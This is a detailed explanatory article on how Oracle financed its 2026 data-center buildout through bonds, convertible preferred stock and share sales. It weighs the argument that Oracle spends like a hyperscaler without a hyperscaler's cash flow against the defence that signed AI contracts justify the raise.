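# Oracle's February 2026 capital raise and the argument that it builds like a hyperscaler without a hyperscaler's cash flow

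## How companies pay for data centers, and what Oracle announced

Oracle, an American company that became known for selling database and business software, now also rents out computing power from data centers. These are large buildings full of servers, which increasingly hold the specialized chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. The rental business, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, is growing fast and is expensive to build. In the year to 31 May 2026, Oracle had revenue of $67.4 billion and spent $55.7 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. It had spent $21.2 billion on such assets the year before.

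Hyperscalers are the companies that build and run computing capacity on the largest scale. The term usually refers to Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft, and people disagree about whether it includes Oracle. On 1 February 2026, Oracle said it would raise $45 to $50 billion from investors to build more computing capacity. Two days later, Liz Hoffman, a journalist at the news outlet Semafor, argued that Oracle was spending like those four companies without the cash-generating businesses that let them pay for it.

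### Cash from the business

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in during a period, after paying wages, electricity, rent, interest and taxes but before spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. That spending is capital expenditure, or capex. Operating cash flow minus capex is free cash flow. Operating cash flow divided by capex is cash coverage, the share of capex that the business itself can pay for. When coverage is below 100%, the company has to cover the rest from savings or outside funding.

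A hypothetical company brings in $10 billion of cash from its business in a year and spends $16 billion on data centers. Its free cash flow is minus $6 billion and its cash coverage is 62.5%. If it can spare $2 billion from its bank account, it still needs $4 billion of external financing, meaning money from lenders or buyers of new shares.

A company in that position may well report a healthy profit, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its years of use, as depreciation, while the company pays for the building and chips when the bills fall due. In the year to May 2026, Oracle's depreciation was $7.6 billion, a fraction of its capex. It reported net income of $17.1 billion, but its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion. Its operating cash flow of $32.0 billion covered about 57% of its capex.

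Free cash flow understates how much cash a company needs, because it doesn't count dividends or debt repayments. Oracle paid $5.8 billion in dividends that year and made $5.0 billion in scheduled debt repayments, which widens the gap from $23.7 billion to about $34.5 billion. Oracle also paid $3.9 billion in interest, which is already deducted from operating cash flow. Each new bond therefore slightly reduces the cash available for building in later years.

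### What outside money costs

A bond is a loan that a company takes from many investors. The company pays interest, usually at a fixed rate called the coupon, and repays the full amount on a set date. Existing shareholders keep their full share of the business, but the company owes interest even in bad years. Bonds with longer terms generally pay higher rates. The fixed-rate bonds Oracle sold in February 2026 pay 4.55% if they mature in three years and 6.85% if they mature in forty. Oracle owes roughly $1.4 billion a year in interest on all the fixed-rate bonds from that sale.

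Lenders charge more when they think repayment is less likely, and credit ratings are a common measure of that likelihood. A rating of BBB- or higher, or its equivalent, is investment grade. If a company is rated below that, many institutions can hold few or none of its bonds, and borrowing costs it more. Ratings can also affect the interest on bank credit. On Oracle's $10 billion revolving credit line, which works somewhat like an overdraft, lenders charge 0.875 to 1.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate, depending on Oracle's rating.

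Common stock carries no interest and never has to be repaid, but selling new shares leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company and its later profits, an effect called dilution. The lower the share price at the time of sale, the greater the dilution. Oracle had 2.88 billion shares outstanding in June 2026. To raise $20 billion at $160 a share, a company with that many shares must issue about 125 million more, an increase of 4.3%. At $136 a share, it must issue about 147 million, or 5.1%. At Oracle's dividend of $2.00 a share, 125 million new shares would receive $250 million a year, which the board could cut if it had to. Borrowing the same $20 billion at the average rate on February's fixed-rate bonds would cost nearly $1.2 billion a year.

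A company can sell common stock through an at-the-market program, in which banks act as its agents and sell new shares in ordinary trading at the current market price. Oracle's agreement lets it choose how much to sell and when, and does not oblige it to sell anything. Oracle can therefore wait for a higher price, though the price may fall while it waits.

Mandatory convertible preferred stock pays a fixed dividend, as a bond pays interest, and automatically converts into common stock on a set date. Oracle's version pays 6.5% a year and converts on 15 January 2029. Each preferred share has a face value of $100,000, though investors bought slices worth $50. Each full share will convert into between about 500 and 625 common shares, depending on the average price of the common stock shortly before conversion.

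Those two limits decide who bears a rise or fall in Oracle's stock:

- Below about $160 a share, the holder of one preferred share receives the maximum of 625 common shares and takes the loss. At $130 they would be worth about $81,000.
- Between about $160 and $200, the number of shares adjusts so that the holder receives $100,000 worth.
- Above about $200, the holder receives the minimum of 500 shares and gains from any further rise. At $250 they would be worth about $125,000.

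The holder gives up the first 25% of any rise in exchange for a dividend several times larger than the one on common stock. Oracle will pay $325 million a year in dividends on the $5 billion it raised, compared with $285 million in interest if it had borrowed the same sum through the ten-year bonds it sold that week. But the dividend payments stop in 2029, and Oracle never has to repay the $5 billion in cash. Conversion will add between 25 and 31 million common shares, about 1% of the total. Free cash flow is calculated before preferred and common dividends, so these payments do not reduce it.

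### The plan of 1 February 2026

Oracle (2026) said it expected to raise $45 to $50 billion, before costs, during calendar year 2026. It said the money would pay for building capacity that AMD, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, TikTok, xAI and other customers had already contracted for.

Oracle planned to raise about half of the money through a "single, one-time issuance" of bonds early in the year, and did not expect to sell any more bonds in 2026. It planned to raise the other half by issuing mandatory convertible preferred stock, which it called a modest portion of the equity, and by selling up to $20 billion of stock through an at-the-market program. Goldman Sachs was to lead the bond sale and Citigroup the two equity sales.

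Oracle said the even split was meant to keep its investment-grade rating. IFR's *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex* (2026) reports that S&P and Fitch rated the company BBB and Moody's gave it the equivalent Baa2, so a downgrade of two steps would have taken it out of investment grade. Borrowing the full $50 billion would have added twice as much debt to a company whose free cash flow was already negative.

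Announcing everything at once also had an advantage. Oracle had been noncommittal about how it would pay for its data centers, and IFR, a trade publication covering capital markets, said that uncertainty was depressing the stock. Shareholders who suspect that a company will need more money, but do not know how much or in what form, have to guess how much their stakes will be diluted. Oracle's program covered a full year and had a stated ceiling, which shareholders could use to estimate their dilution.

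Oracle's statement about further bonds was an expectation rather than a commitment, so it was weaker than some readers may have thought. In the cautionary text at the end of the announcement, Oracle said that new commercial opportunities might cause it to reconsider its capital needs.

### How Oracle carried it out

Oracle finished the debt half of the raise almost immediately, selling $25 billion of bonds on Monday 2 February. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) called the demand a record. The bonds came in eight parts, with repayment dates from 2029 to 2066.

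The preferred stock sale followed on 5 February and raised $5 billion. Oracle had offered investors a dividend of between 6.25% and 7.25% and settled on 6.5%, near the low end. Bankers on the deal told IFR that Oracle could have sold more. It had also left out the usual option to enlarge the sale by 15%, which would have raised another $750 million. Both choices are consistent with a company that had budgeted a fixed sum and wanted no more equity in this form. According to IFR, the equity parts of the raise also helped Oracle get better terms on the much larger bond sale, because new shareholders' money absorbs losses before lenders' money does.

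Oracle took longer to raise the largest equity portion, the common stock covered by an at-the-market agreement it signed on 2 February. In March, Oracle (2026) confirmed that it had raised $30 billion within days of the announcement but had not yet begun selling common stock. By 31 May it had still sold none. It then sold the entire $20 billion, before commissions, from June to August, as Oracle (2026) reported in its September results.

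Within seven months Oracle had raised $50 billion, the top of its range, in the even split it had described. The day after the February announcement, Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) had said the thing to watch was whether $50 billion would be enough. The expectation about bonds did not last the year, because on 2 November Oracle moved to raise another $20 billion through bonds and new shares, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026).

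### Fiscal years and calendar years

In its June results, Oracle (2026) said it had raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity in fiscal year 2026. Debt was about nine-tenths of that total, which at first seems to contradict the company's promise to raise half its funding through debt.

The difference comes from the dates covered. Oracle's fiscal year, the twelve months it uses for its accounts, ends on 31 May, so fiscal 2026 ran from June 2025 to May 2026. That period includes an $18 billion bond sale from September 2025, months before the February plan, but excludes the common stock, which Oracle sold after the fiscal year ended.

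| Sale | Amount | Oracle's fiscal year | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds, September 2025 | $18 billion | 2026 | 2025 |
| Bonds, February 2026 | $25 billion | 2026 | 2026 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock, February 2026 | $5 billion | 2026 | 2026 |
| Common stock, June to August 2026 | $20 billion | 2027 | 2026 |

The first three rows make up the fiscal-year total of $48 billion, and the last three make up the $50 billion of the February plan. The totals are easy to confuse, but only $30 billion appears in both, so adding them counts that amount twice. Reading the fiscal-year figure as a report on the February plan would lead to the wrong conclusion that Oracle skipped most of the planned equity.

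Oracle's financing package and its $50 billion capex forecast were similar in size but covered different periods. The package was for the calendar year, while the forecast was for the fiscal year ending in May. IFR matched the package to "the US$50bn of capex planned for this year" despite this difference. Actual capex for that fiscal year was higher than forecast, at $55.7 billion, and $20 billion of the package arrived only after the fiscal year had ended.

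Oracle also did not spend all the money as it raised it. Its cash and short-term investments grew from $11.2 billion to $31.9 billion over fiscal 2026, helped by $4.9 billion from selling investments, mostly its stake in the chip designer Ampere. Part of that year's borrowing was therefore available for the next year's construction, so the amount raised is a poor measure of the business's cash shortfall that year, which free cash flow measures directly.

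Comparisons between companies need the same care. Microsoft's fiscal year ends on 30 June, a month after Oracle's, so their fiscal 2026 figures cover nearly the same period. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta end their fiscal years on 31 December, so Oracle's fiscal 2026 shares only seven months with their 2025 accounts and five with their 2026 accounts. Spending has been climbing so steeply that a few months make a large difference. Oracle's fiscal 2026 includes five months after the end of calendar 2025, which makes its spending look higher beside another company's 2025 figures. Single quarters line up better, since Oracle's end in August, November, February and May, each one month before a quarter-end at the other four companies.

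## The case that Oracle cannot afford the race

The day after Oracle sold its bonds, Hoffman (2026) argued in *The AI race is getting monstrously expensive. Can Oracle afford it?* that some companies can pay for AI construction and others can't, and that Oracle may be one that can't. The main comparison in her short opinion column is between Oracle and four other companies, but she gave no cash-flow figures for any of the five. Platformonomics' blog post *Why Can’t Oracle Afford Data Centers?* (2025) made a version of this argument five months earlier, when Oracle's free cash flow was already negative and falling.

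### What the argument rests on

Hoffman wrote that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have cash cows, mature businesses that bring in far more cash than they need to keep going, and that Oracle doesn't. According to Hoffman, this is why investors mostly let the four companies spend billions on AI without complaint. The claim about Oracle is too strong, since its operations brought in $32.0 billion in cash in fiscal 2026. It is more defensible to say that Oracle's cash is small relative to what it is building.

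Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, bet against Oracle but avoided betting against Meta, Alphabet or Microsoft, according to *Investor Michael Burry reveals options bet against Oracle* (Reinicke and Wittenstein, 2026). He expected those three to rein in their spending, absorb the losses on any data centers they did not need, and continue to dominate their main businesses. A profitable main business therefore pays for a company's construction and also helps it survive if the construction was a mistake. Burry owned options that typically gain value when Oracle's shares fall, so he stood to profit if others agreed with him.

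Hoffman also argued that Oracle behaves like a hyperscaler but has the balance sheet and investor expectations of an old-school software company. IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026) put Oracle's debt at almost $133 billion after the February bond sale. Oracle was already in debt when the AI boom began because it had borrowed heavily in the 2010s to buy other companies and its own shares.

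Oracle spends far fewer dollars than the hyperscalers, but its spending is very large for a company of its size. IFR listed 2026 capex plans of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and up to $135 billion at Meta, while Oracle forecast $50 billion for its fiscal year. Oracle's capex in fiscal 2026 came to 83% of its revenue.

Investors who bought Oracle shares for a software company's steady profits may dislike its heavy spending on construction, but Hoffman offered no evidence about who Oracle's shareholders are or what they want. The dividend is a more concrete example of a long-standing practice that now competes with construction for cash. Martin Peers of The Information (2026) wrote in January that Oracle could "ill afford" the $1.4 billion it was about to pay out for the quarter.

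Oracle had also promised $248 billion in rent under leases that accountants did not count as debt. Hoffman treated the rent as debt, a judgment others share. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a 2026 study from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, uses the term "shadow borrowing" for obligations that work like debt but are largely off company balance sheets. The study links such arrangements to hyperscalers in general, so they don't by themselves set Oracle apart.

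Hoffman then discussed OpenAI, Oracle's largest customer. After news reports suggested that Nvidia might back away from investing $100 billion in OpenAI, Oracle said on X that it was highly confident in OpenAI's ability to "raise funds and meet its commitments". One venture capitalist called this "bank-run language", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds*. Hoffman pointed out that Oracle's statement mentioned OpenAI's ability to raise money but not its ability to make money.

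She was right to notice that this was an odd thing for a supplier to announce, but she went too far when she wrote that the AI economy runs on venture investors' fear of missing out rather than on paying customers. Roytburg put OpenAI's revenue at just over $20 billion a year, which is far below its spending commitments but does come from customers.

The more serious worry is that Oracle and OpenAI both depend on investors. Oracle raises money to build for OpenAI, which needs to raise money to pay Oracle. If investors lose faith in AI, OpenAI may have trouble paying at the same time as Oracle has trouble borrowing.

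Hoffman concluded that for Oracle the game "may already be too expensive to play". Oracle's accounts can show how much it needs, but this is still a forecast, because whether Oracle can afford the race also depends on what investors will agree to in later years. The race may be too expensive for Oracle's rivals as well. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* describes a July 2026 study by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, in which companies competing for a few dominant positions commit too much and leave the whole industry exposed to disappointing revenue. If he is right, a business that generates steady cash helps a company survive the race but doesn't make the race a good investment.

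Hoffman noted, as a counterargument, that investors had placed a record $129 billion of orders for Oracle's bonds, compared with $125 billion for a slightly larger Meta sale a few months earlier. The orders were more than five times what Oracle sold, which is strong evidence that it could borrow on 2 February 2026 but little evidence of whether it could in 2027. Order books also tend to exaggerate demand, because investors who expect to get only part of what they request often request more than they want. In a separate note, Hoffman added that Oracle had $523 billion of contracted future revenue to set against its leases, with more than half of it expected from OpenAI.

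### Why the source of the money should matter

It isn't obvious that building with outside financing leaves a company worse off. In *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, Modigliani and Miller (1958) showed that, under ideal conditions, the source of a company's funding doesn't affect the combined value of its shares and debt.

Their proof relies on investors trading until any difference in value disappears. Suppose two companies own identical data centers with identical prospects, and only one has debt. If investors valued the indebted company more highly, its shareholders could sell their shares, borrow on their own account and buy shares in the debt-free company. They would have the same debt per dollar invested as before and earn more. If investors valued the indebted company less highly, the debt-free company's shareholders could sell their shares, buy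 a mixture of the indebted company's shares and bonds, and also earn more.

The same reasoning shows that cheap borrowing can't make a poor project worthwhile. In one of their examples, investors require a 10% return on a company's line of business, and the company borrows $100 at 4% for a project that will earn 8%. Although the project earns twice the interest, investors who require 10% will value its $8 a year at only $80. The company owes $100, so its shareholders have lost $20. The required return is also 10% if the company uses its own cash, because shareholders could otherwise have taken that cash and earned 10% elsewhere.

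This is a problem for Hoffman's argument. Under these conditions, Microsoft's cash is no cheaper a source of funding than Oracle's bonds, and a data center that is a bad investment for Oracle is just as bad for Microsoft if the risks and returns are the same. It would matter only whether Oracle's contracts earn enough to justify their risk, not whether Oracle has another business that generates plenty of cash.

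But the conditions are hard to meet. Investors must be able to borrow on much the same terms as companies and must agree about what each company can expect to earn. In *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984), Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf dropped the assumption of shared knowledge and asked what happens when managers know more than the investors they are asking for money.

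Imagine a company whose existing business is worth either $200 billion or $100 billion. The managers know which, but investors think the two are equally likely. The company can spend $50 billion on data centers that will be worth $60 billion, but it has no spare cash and must sell shares. If investors expect it to sell shares in either case, they value it at $160 billion before the new money comes in, which is the business's average value of $150 billion plus the $10 billion gain. The new shareholders get about 24% of the company for their $50 billion.

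If the business is really worth $200 billion, that is a bad deal for the existing shareholders. After the company builds, it will be worth $260 billion and their 76% will be worth about $198 billion, less than the $200 billion they would have had if it had built nothing. Managers who put existing shareholders first will therefore turn down a project worth $10 billion more than it costs. Investors know this, so they take a share sale as a sign that the business is worth only $100 billion, and the share price drops when the company announces one. If the company had $50 billion to spare, it would build in both cases.

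Debt is less prone to this problem, because a lender is owed a fixed amount and loses little from misjudging the business as long as the company can repay. Companies in this position should prefer to use their own cash, then borrow, and sell shares only as a last resort. This makes Hoffman's argument much stronger. Oracle's managers know more than outsiders do about its contracts and building schedules, and outsiders know even less about OpenAI, which is private. Even if Oracle is building excellent data centers, it could have to sell its shares for less than they are worth, a loss that a rival with enough cash avoids.

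The events of February are a poor test of the theory. Under the theory, Oracle's shares should have fallen after the announcement, but they rose about 2% in early trading that Monday and began to fall only after the post about OpenAI. Investors already suspected that Oracle needed money, and they learned from the announcement how much. IFR reported that the shares ended the week 14.7% below Monday's close, but by then investors were reacting to much more than the share sale.

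Economists have also disagreed about how to tell when a company is short of outside money. Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen's *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* compared fast-growing American manufacturers that used up all their internal cash with mature ones that paid dividends. Investment followed cash flow more closely at the companies most likely, under their model, to face limits on outside finance. Kaplan and Zingales's *Do Financing Constraints Explain Why Investment is Correlated with Cash Flow?* (1995) examined 49 of the low-dividend companies from that study individually. It found only 15% of company-years in which there was any question about whether the company could get the money to invest more. It also found that investment followed cash flow more closely at the companies that seemed less constrained, the reverse of what the earlier explanation implied.

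This method suits Oracle better than looking only at its cash flow. A company short of cash is constrained only if outsiders refuse to fund the shortfall or charge too much to do so, and in February 2026 they readily funded Oracle's.

### Having to come back every year

A data center earns no rent until it opens, so its builder has to keep paying for construction even when investors are pessimistic. IFR cited forecasts compiled by the data company LSEG in which Oracle's free cash flow stayed negative through fiscal 2028, with a combined shortfall of about $63 billion over three years. Singh reported for Reuters that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the financing plan "buys time" but did not expect positive free cash flow before fiscal 2029.

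The risk that Oracle will fail to raise money on terms it can bear accumulates with each year it depends on investors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it has a 90% chance of succeeding in any given year. If each year is independent of the others, its chance of succeeding three years in a row is only about 73%. A company that can build from its own cash avoids this risk.

Modigliani and Miller themselves argued in a footnote that charging more interest can't fully protect lenders, because beyond some point the interest makes bankruptcy more likely. Lenders respond by tightening restrictions on the borrower, and eventually they stop lending.

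Oracle had shown signs of strain before the raise. Its debt had traded like junk-rated debt for weeks, according to Bloomberg Law, and IFR reported that banks were struggling to sell on to other lenders $38 billion of loans for two data centers in Texas and Wisconsin. One portfolio manager told IFR that by selling equity as well as bonds, Oracle showed it knew it "cannot rely on the investment-grade market to fund all of this".

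Oracle can protect itself by raising money before it needs it, as it did with the February plan. Tom Murphy, who manages investment-grade credit at Columbia Threadneedle Investments, told IFR that the plan gave Oracle "a runway for the year", after which investors would have to reassess its needs. Oracle went back to investors after nine months.

### Others who were worried, and about what

Fortune's coverage that week featured Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, as a leading skeptic. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*, quoted her saying that she checked the price of insurance on Oracle's debt every morning. She had said this the previous October, so she was not commenting on the February plan, but her remark supports Hoffman's description of Oracle as a bellwether for worries about AI. Bloomberg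 Law's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) reported that traders preferred this insurance as a way to bet against the AI boom. Its price is an imperfect guide to Oracle's own finances because some buyers were worried about AI in general.

Shalett's concern was also broader than Hoffman's. Hoffman distinguished Oracle from its richer rivals, while Shalett saw one of those rivals, Meta, moving toward the kind of financing that made Oracle look risky. Her example in Edwards (2025), *Debt financing in AI is a signal tech’s bull market is ‘getting*, was the $30 billion of debt financing Meta had arranged for a data center in Louisiana. She argued that a company comes under more pressure to earn a return once it builds with debt instead of its own cash. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, likewise expected AI companies in general to shift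 from operating cash flow to debt, though they judged the risks to the wider economy and financial system to be moderate.

In research that Lichtenberg and Roytburg described, Bank of America's Yuri Seliger and Sohyun Marie Lee called uncertainty about hyperscaler borrowing the key risk going into 2026, and thought Oracle had reduced it by announcing a single bond sale for the year. They were concerned with how many new bonds investors would have to absorb rather than whether Oracle could afford its data centers. The doubts about OpenAI and the leases were Lichtenberg and Roytburg's own.

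Lindsay Tyler and David Hamburger, credit analysts at Morgan Stanley, took a view closer to Hoffman's. They warned that Oracle's funding needs over three years might test how much bond investors could supply, according to Markets Media Europe's *Investor Demand* (2026). But they had expected Oracle to sell equity only when its investment-grade rating was in greater danger, and they gave it credit for acting sooner.

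Burry agreed with Hoffman that Oracle was in trouble but disagreed about why. *‘Too Late’ For Oracle, Warns Michael Burry* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reported that he wrote "Oracle didn't need to do this" on the day of the bond sale and added that it was now too late. Burry thought Oracle had chosen to put a great business at risk, while Hoffman thought it lacked the money to build. Good contracts would answer Burry's objection by giving Oracle a reason to build, but they would answer Hoffman's only if the money from them arrived before investors stopped funding Oracle.

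## The case that signed contracts justify the raise

Oracle defended the raise by saying it was raising money to meet "contracted demand", meaning capacity it had already sold. On this view, the cash shortfall comes from spending now to earn revenue that customers have already agreed to pay, and isn't a sign of a weak business.

Oracle also says it is selective about the contracts it signs. On a December 2025 call with analysts, transcribed in AllMind's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said the company checks land, power, chip supply, labor, capital needs and profitability before it accepts a contract. Doug Kehring, then its principal financial officer, added that Oracle would expand further only if "the capital is available on favorable terms". These conditions limit new commitments, but Oracle still has to deliver on the contracts it has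 already signed, whatever investors charge for capital.

The cash shortfall comes from timing. Oracle mostly leases its data centers and buys the equipment inside them. Kehring said Oracle pays nothing on a lease until the landlord delivers a finished building with power, and that it buys the equipment very late in construction. Magouyrk said Oracle then has costs without revenue for only a couple of months.

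The revenue takes much longer to arrive. In June 2026, Oracle expected to recognize 12% of its signed revenue within a year and another 34% over the following two years, according to moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*. More than half would come after that.

### The plan of October 2025

In October 2025, Oracle had given analysts forecasts of the results it expected from the contracts. Magouyrk (2025), in *Financial Analyst Meeting*, covered cloud infrastructure, and Kehring (2025), in *Oracle Financial Analyst Meeting*, covered the whole company. The earnings figures exclude some costs, such as stock-based pay.

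| Fiscal year | Cloud infrastructure revenue | Total revenue | Adjusted earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | $10 billion | $57 billion | $6.03 |
| 2026 | $18 billion | $67 billion | $6.85 |
| 2027 | $34 billion | $85 billion | $8.00 |
| 2028 | $77 billion | $130 billion | $10.65 |
| 2029 | $129 billion | $185 billion | $16.00 |
| 2030 | $166 billion | $225 billion | $21.00 |

Cloud infrastructure accounts for $156 billion of the $168 billion in planned growth. Five weeks earlier, Oracle had forecast $144 billion of infrastructure revenue for 2030. It raised that forecast after signing $65 billion of new contracts in thirty days.

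Most of this growth is in Oracle's least profitable kind of cloud business, so the plan relies on volume. Oracle expected a gross margin of 30% to 40% on AI infrastructure, meaning the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service but before overheads, interest and tax. It expected 65% to 80% on cloud services for ordinary business customers.

The plan did not say how much Oracle would have to spend. CRN's *How Oracle Is Differentiating For The Agentic AI Era* reported an estimate by the investment bank William Blair that Oracle might need ten gigawatts of AI capacity, costing about $250 billion in capex, and would run $49 billion short of cash. Oracle's free cash flow deficit in fiscal 2026 alone was nearly half that shortfall.

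So far, Oracle has kept to the plan. Its fiscal 2026 revenue matched the forecast, and its adjusted earnings without one-time investment gains were $6.83 a share, two cents short. In September 2026, it forecast fiscal 2027 revenue of at least $90 billion, $5 billion more than planned, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In the same forecast, earnings were $8.10 a share, only ten cents more than planned. The steepest growth in the plan is still to come, and Oracle left its 2030 revenue and earnings targets unchanged in October 2026, according to *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a Chinese-language report from 财联社.

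### One contract, from first outlay to payback

Oracle's October 2025 presentation included an example of an AI contract that brings in $10 billion a year for six years. Oracle put the cost at $39 billion, with $570 million spent before any revenue arrives and $6.4 billion a year after that. That leaves $21 billion of the revenue, a gross margin of 35%. Magouyrk called the example "illustrative of even the very largest customers" (Ford, 2025, *Oracle declines on concerns about fulfilling AI cloud demand*).

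These are accounting costs, which spread the price of equipment over the life of the contract. When a Bernstein analyst asked about the same data center's cash flow, Magouyrk said it depended on who paid for the equipment. Oracle would need the most cash if it bought everything up front, and the presentation includes enough detail to estimate the cash flow in that case.

Land, buildings and power make up 35% of the $39 billion, or about $13.7 billion. The other 65%, or about $25.3 billion, is for computing, networking and storage equipment, close to William Blair's estimate of $25 billion per gigawatt. Spread over six years, the cost of the equipment is $4.2 billion of the $6.4 billion annual cost. Oracle pays the remaining $2.2 billion each year for the building and power.

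If the $570 million is also for the building and power, Oracle has spent about $25.9 billion by the time service starts. It then takes in $7.8 billion a year after paying for the building and power. It recovers the money it spent about 3.3 years into service, and the rest of the contract brings in the $21 billion.

The table shows how this changes with the margin and the opening date. It holds revenue constant, so a lower margin means higher running costs. The interest column shows the interest if Oracle borrows the full outlay at 6%, roughly the average rate on its February bonds. All figures exclude tax and overheads.

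| Case | Payback without interest | Payback with 6% interest | Cash left after six years of service, before interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% margin | 3.1 years | 3.4 years | $24 billion |
| 35% margin (Oracle's example) | 3.3 years | 3.7 years | $21 billion |
| 30% margin | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | $18 billion |
| 14% margin | 4.5 years | 5.3 years | $8 billion |
| 35% margin, opens a year late with equipment already bought | 4.3 years | 5.0 years | $21 billion |

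The payback period starts on the planned opening date and varies little across the range of margins Oracle expects. The 14% case is based on a report by The Information, cited by Ford, that some of Oracle's AI cloud arrangements had recently earned that margin. It is a severe test, because margins are low while a site is filling up, but at 14% Oracle would need most of the contract just to get its money back.

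Oracle says its contracts protect its margin. Magouyrk told analysts in June that the company offers a fixed price only when it knows its costs, and otherwise lets the price move with them. Without a fixed price, the customer would pay for a rise in memory prices.

The cost of a delay depends on whether Oracle has already bought the equipment. If it hasn't, a late building moves the whole schedule back, and payback takes about as long as before. If it has, and the equipment sits idle for a year, Oracle owes about $1.6 billion in interest on it with no revenue coming in. The table assumes the customer still takes six full years of service. If the contract instead ends on its original date, Oracle also loses $7.8 billion of cash, more than a third of the profit.

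Hilary Maxson, who became Oracle's chief financial officer in 2026, gave analysts a more flattering measure in June. She said large projects earn a return on invested capital "in the high 20s" percent once they reach full revenue. She calculates this by adding depreciation to after-tax operating profit and dividing by the original investment. With a 20% tax rate and no overheads, Oracle's example gives 28%, which is consistent with her range.

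But adding depreciation counts the recovery of the original outlay as part of the return, so a project that made no profit would still show a 17% return. The annual rate of return on the project's cash flows is a better figure to compare with the cost of money. In Oracle's example, that rate is roughly 16% after tax, counting each year's cash at the end of the year, which is well above what Oracle pays lenders. At a 14% margin it falls to about 7%, which leaves little to compensate shareholders for the risk.

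Oracle needs far less money when customers pay for the equipment. It told analysts in June that it had $75 billion of contracts in which customers prepaid or supplied their own hardware, and that margins on these were no lower than on its other contracts. They made up about 12% of its signed revenue, so they reduce the amount Oracle must raise for new work more than they reduce the cost of the work it had already agreed to do.

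### Why a growing business runs short of cash

A company that keeps signing profitable contracts can run short of cash for years. Suppose a company starts one profitable project like Oracle's example every year. In the first year it spends $25.9 billion and collects nothing. In the second it spends the same again but collects $7.8 billion from the first project, so the shortfall drops to $18.1 billion. The shortfall is $10.3 billion in the third year and $2.5 billion in the fourth, and in the fifth the company collects more than it spends. By then it has needed about $57 billion of outside money.

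If the company doubles how much it builds each year, the shortfall never closes, because spending always exceeds the income from earlier projects. With these figures, the company can fund itself only if that growth stays below about 20% a year. Oracle's capex more than doubled in fiscal 2026, so its free cash flow would have been negative even if every contract had been excellent. Negative cash flow therefore doesn't prove that Oracle is making bad investments.

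Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote in October 2025 that the business was "still in its infancy" and that its profitability would very likely improve over the next few years. Maxson said in September 2026 that each project generates a lot of cash soon after it reaches full capacity, which makes the business "self funding at some point". She said the timing depends on how much more Oracle decides to build.

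Morningstar's *Are we as bullish on Oracle as the market?* raised its estimate of the value of Oracle's shares from $205 to $330, even though it forecast three years of negative free cash flow. Morningstar saw further gains if Oracle could turn its bookings into revenue as planned.

However, equity usually suits a young business better than debt, and Oracle raised half of its $50 billion from lenders. Under the growth argument, Oracle also depends on investors while it grows, like the company in the example above, which has to find outside money four years in a row.

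### What analysts liked about the raise

Most of the praise in February was for the mix of debt and equity. Guggenheim analysts thought it clearly signaled to bond investors and rating agencies that Oracle was committed to its investment-grade rating, according to Reuters' *Oracle shares gain as $50 billion raise eases data-center funding fears* (2026). Barclays analysts expected debt markets to be calmer because the new equity would reduce how much Oracle had to borrow.

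Raimo Lenschow of Barclays also thought the shares were too cheap. He argued that a price of 18 times expected 2027 earnings did not reflect growth prospects of more than 30% a year (Longport, *With the financing issue resolved, can Oracle's AI story be repriced?*, 2026). Dan Ives of Wedbush, whom Axios called a "tech bull", saw the raise as Oracle "doubling down on its AI efforts".

An analyst can approve of how Oracle chose to raise $50 billion and still doubt that the data centers will earn enough. Morgan Stanley's credit analysts expected an "initially constructive" reaction from bond investors, though the analysts were worried about later years, according to Markets Media Europe. Bernstein addressed the contracts more directly in October 2025, when it called concerns about the profitability of Oracle's AI business "overblown".

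### Customers, opening dates and chips

The defence assumes that customers will pay. Oracle's announcement listed a change in a customer's "ability to fund its commitments" among the risks to its plans. In the example contract, the customer must pay for more than three years before Oracle gets its money back. Oracle also expected more than half of its signed revenue to come from OpenAI. In March 2026, Oracle said some of the largest buyers of AI computing had recently strengthened their finances "quite substantially", though it did not name them. New funding makes the next year's payments safer but gives less assurance about payments in the fifth or sixth year.

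A Jefferies analyst asked in December what Oracle would have to do if a large customer couldn't pay. Magouyrk answered that Oracle could transfer capacity to another customer within hours, and that customers typically started using all of it within two or three days. That shows the equipment is easy to reassign, but not that Oracle could quickly find another customer willing to pay $10 billion a year.

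Oracle also has to open its sites on time, and its recent record is encouraging. It delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity in the quarter to August 2026, 73% of what it delivered in the previous fiscal year. By September it had handed over 75% of the capacity at its site in Abilene, Texas. But Oracle did not expect to begin deliveries at four other very large sites, in Texas, New Mexico, Michigan and Wisconsin, until 2027. An analyst at Mizuho asked in September about possible delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin.

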